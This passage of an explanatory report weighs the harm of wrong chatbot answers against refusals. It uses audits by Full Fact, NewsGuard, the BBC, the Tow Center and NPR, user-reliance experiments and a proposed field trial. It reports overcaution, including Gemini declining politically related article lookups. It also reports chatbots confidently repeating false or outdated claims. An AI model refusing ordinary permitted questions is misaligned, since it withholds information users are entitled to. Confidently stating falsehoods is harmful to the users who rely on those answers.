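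The British charity Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, describes many reliable answers, but also outdated facts presented as current. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* gives two examples. In September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots also put weekly support for asylum seekers at £8.86, a rate that had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Most British readers would spot the first error at once, but few would notice the second, and people who depend on the payment have the most to lose from believing it.

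### Did products that declined more make fewer errors?

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests leading chatbots on false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributes the rise in errors to a trade-off: once chatbots could search the web, they stopped declining to answer and repeated more falsehoods. Two NewsGuard audits from the intervening months complicate that account: *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) and a June 2025 test of 11 models (NewsGuard, 2025).

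| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Declined | Debunked it | False claims as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

From the first row to the last, abstentions fell by 31 percentage points, false answers rose by 17 and correct debunks rose by 14, which fits the trade-off. If a false answer does at least as much harm as a debunk does good, users were better off with the chatbots of August 2024. But the December chatbots declined fairly often and still had the highest error rate of the four. NewsGuard chooses new false claims as stories appear, and harder claims in a given month could easily outweigh the effect of declining.

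None of the ten chatbots in the August 2025 audit declined to answer, so their false-claim rates can be compared at the same abstention rate. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* lists rates from 10% for Claude and about 17% for Gemini to 57% for Inflection's chatbot. The highest rate was almost six times the lowest, and abstention can't explain the difference, so the choice of model and sources must matter a great deal.

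The BBC's own results run against the trade-off. Its journalists had tested the same four assistants in December 2024, and BBC/EBU compare that round with the BBC's share of the 2025 audit. Refusals fell from 13 to one, while the share of responses with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. The rounds had only 362 and 237 responses, so the change in accuracy could be chance, though the overall fall in significant issues is probably too large for that. The BBC also switched from paid to free versions of three of the assistants between rounds.

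The Tow Center's comparison of paid and free products fits the expected pattern better. Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 gave more correct answers than their free counterparts, but also more wrong ones, mainly because they declined less often.

For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on recent false claims by China, Iran and Russia. Google's AI summaries appeared for 27 of them and debunked most of the claims. Bing's appeared for fewer than half (at most 14), and most of those failed to debunk the claim. The comparison is rough with so few Bing summaries, but Bing wasn't limiting them to questions it could answer well. After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them.

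In these audits, a product's abstention rate is a poor guide to its error rate because products also differ in their models, documents, answer length and grounds for declining. A cleaner comparison changes only the abstention threshold. Şenol did this in a test without documents, and the strictest setting cut wrong answers by about four points. This supports the claim that abstention reduces the errors that appear on a screen, the first of the four steps.

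### When people accept a wrong answer

The wording of an answer has a large effect on whether people accept it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people would rely on 84% of answers that began "I am sure it's", 68% of those that began with the fairly neutral "I would answer it's", and 4% of those that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Every rate is a multiple of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, but the gap between 84% and 4% is far too wide to be due to chance.

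A strong warning also discourages people from using right answers. Suppose an assistant gives 100 doubtful answers, of which 70 are right, and a warning cuts reliance from 84% to 4% for right and wrong answers alike. Users then avoid 24 errors but lose 56 right answers. That may be acceptable if they have a reliable way to check the answers, but otherwise the warning has much the same effect as an abstention.

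In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether hedges in AI responses improve people's own answers. They had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with responses from a fictional AI search engine. When the responses began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant.

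The finding is more than two years old, and users may have since learned to skim past hedges. Microsoft presents first-person hedges as a design option, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and that developers should test them with their system's users.

Experts also accept wrong advice. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment on treatment decisions, bad predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy, and withholding those predictions only partly restored it. The experiment did not measure patient outcomes.

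### Sources, explanations and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) looked at other features of an answer. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT and noticed that participants relied on explanations, looked for sources and grew suspicious when an answer contradicted itself. They then separated these effects in a larger experiment.

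In August 2024, 308 American adults each answered eight yes-or-no style questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The researchers took the questions from books of surprising facts and kept only those that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly.

The last two columns below are calculated from the measured rates. They show how many questions people would get right if the AI were right half the time, as it was in the experiment, or 90% of the time.

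| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | People right, AI 50% accurate | People right, AI 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They raised acceptance of right answers by about six points and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by ten. The rise wasn't statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two effects was.

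If an assistant already shows sources, a cautious designer might drop the explanations so that people accept fewer errors. With an assistant that is right 90% of the time, this would prevent about nine accepted errors in every 1,000 answers but lead people to reject nearly 60 more right answers. At that accuracy, dropping the explanations makes sense only if accepting an error is about seven times as harmful as rejecting a right answer. Below an accuracy of about 57%, people do better without the explanations even if the two mistakes are equally harmful.

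Source links reduced acceptance of wrong answers, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. Another 45 clicked in all four tasks that had links. Participants clicked a link for about 28% of the wrong answers that came with links and no explanation. If those clicks account for the whole ten-point fall in acceptance, more than a third of them changed someone's mind. In written comments, 45 participants said they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the linked page.

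The links in the study by Kim and colleagues were unusually good. All were real and relevant, and they were mostly accurate, so a person who clicked had a fair chance of finding the AI's error, whereas a citation to an outdated handbook page would confirm it. When the AI was wrong, sources also raised people's average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, although more than two-thirds of these people submitted the wrong answer.

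Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered "yes" when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with self-contradicting explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance on three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the gap.

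If a verifier that edits drafts deleted the population figures but left the "yes", the answer would still be wrong, and readers would have lost the clue to the error. A system that finds a contradiction should therefore check the main answer again before it removes the sentence that conflicts with it.

Participants had nothing at stake in these trivia questions, and they finished the study in about 15 minutes. An employee deciding whether to take unpaid leave would presumably check more carefully, though perhaps not if the answer looked routine.

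### Harm from answers withheld

Critics of AI assistants also count refusals as faults. The toolkit that the BBC and EBU published with their audit lists refusing a legitimate news question and using an over-confident tone among an assistant's failings. NewsGuard said that chatbots that refused to answer had "left users in the dark".

In the Tow Center's test, Gemini declined to identify articles that seemed to concern politics, responding that it couldn't help with elections and political figures. These refusals had nothing to do with missing evidence, so they resemble safety refusals more than abstentions. An audit that counts both as "declined" can't show whether a product needs more documents or a different policy.

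The loss from a withheld answer depends on what the user does next. Suppose the staff assistant declines to show a draft answer about pay that is 30% likely to be wrong. The user's chance of getting a wrong answer would fall to 5% if they asked HR instead, but rise to 40% if they asked a general chatbot that has never seen the handbook.

| Employees who turn to the chatbot instead of HR | Wrong answers after an abstention |
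|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Half | 22.5% |
| 71% | 30% |
| All | 40% |

If more than 71% of employees turn to the chatbot, declining leaves them with more wrong answers than showing the draft would have. These rates are invented, but the same calculation applies to any product whose users can easily turn to a worse alternative. A button that sends the question to HR reduces harm partly by keeping people from using that alternative.

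Someone who leaves an abstaining assistant for a search engine may end up worse informed about the news than someone who asks another chatbot. NPR found that chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. The chatbots did better even though the test was lenient toward search engines. A page of results failed only if all its relevant links gave false information, so one accurate link was enough to pass, even if the user would have clicked a false one.

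### What a trial of harm would need

The strongest evidence would come from a field trial that gave people the same assistant with and without abstention, or with and without a verifier, and measured their losses. Each randomised study so far has some of these elements.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Karnatak and colleagues' trial of AVA | Access to the whole product | Hours saved, and work completed |
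| Wolczynski and colleagues | Whether an adviser sometimes abstained | Acceptance of advice that was always correct |
| Nahar and colleagues | Whether an assistant sometimes abstained, and its reasons | Satisfaction and perceived accuracy |
| Kim and colleagues (2025) | Sources, explanations and the AI's accuracy | Acceptance, and right answers to trivia questions |

None of these studies varied abstention or verification in a working product and then measured what users lost. AVA's trial took place in real use, but people with access got its documents, citations and abstentions together, so even if access had brought a large benefit, the trial couldn't have shown which of these produced it.

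Individual cases show that a wrong answer can lead to financial loss. Moffatt paid too much for a flight, and the lawyer in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* had to pay more than $38,000. These cases can't be used to estimate how often such losses occur, because nobody knows how many people received similar answers and ignored them, or relied on them and never complained.

Rare losses require a large trial. Suppose one user in 200 makes a costly mistake with the ordinary assistant, and abstention would halve that rate. With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

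n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At rates of 0.5% and 0.25%, n is about 9,400 per group, or nearly 19,000 people in all. AVA's trial began with 2,764 people, and 364 of them answered the last survey.

A large employer or a consumer service could reach that number. Finding the losses would be harder, because a survey would miss everyone who never learned that an answer was wrong. For parental leave, the company could compare employees' questions with their later claims and look for people who gave up pay they were entitled to. It would need to tell employees about the study and correct any errors it found.

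Such a trial should assign each person to one version, rather than assigning each question separately, because one abstention can change how someone treats the next answer. It could also compare two reasonable abstention thresholds instead of switching abstention off, so that nobody would have to use a version the company considered unsafe.

### Fewer errors, same harm

Halving an assistant's error rate halves the harm if nothing else in the chain changes. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time, starting from the earlier example of an assistant that gave 60 wrong answers to 1,000 questions.

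| What happens | Wrong answers shown | Wrong answers accepted | Loss from wrong answers | Loss from withheld answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 | 45 | £3,600 | £500 | £4,100 |
| Errors halve and nothing else changes | 30 | 22.5 | £1,800 | £500 | £2,300 |
| People also accept 90% of the remaining errors instead of 75% | 30 | 27 | £2,160 | £500 | £2,660 |
| The system also withholds two more useful answers for each error avoided | 30 | 22.5 | £1,800 | £1,100 | £2,900 |
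| The errors that disappear are mostly trivial | 30 | 22.5 | £3,420 | £500 | £3,920 |
| All three complications together | 30 | 27 | £4,104 | £1,100 | £5,204 |

Greater acceptance and extra abstentions each remove some of the benefit, but harm still falls by at least £1,200. The severity of the remaining errors matters far more. If the assistant stops making mistakes about canteen hours but keeps making them about pay, its error rate falls but employees lose almost as much as before. With all three complications combined, total harm is higher than at the start.

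Benchmarks don't usually measure the harm from confident wrong answers, because they give every question the same weight. A model can gain ten points on short factual questions without improving on the few where a wrong answer would cost somebody money. Graders also know they are running a test, so their scores don't reflect what happens when a user glances at a familiar citation and moves on.

Use can also grow. If employees trust the better assistant and ask it 2,000 questions instead of 1,000, the number of wrong answers rises from 30 to 60 again. They also get twice as many right answers, so the company may well be better off overall.

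An operator can make its tests better reflect harm by weighting each question by the cost of a wrong answer. Suppose a mistake about the canteen costs an employee £1 and one about leave pay costs £300. If employees acted on every wrong answer, a version that gets 20 canteen questions wrong would cost them £20, while a version that gets one leave pay question wrong would cost them £300. The second version would still score higher on an unweighted test, because it made one error instead of 20.
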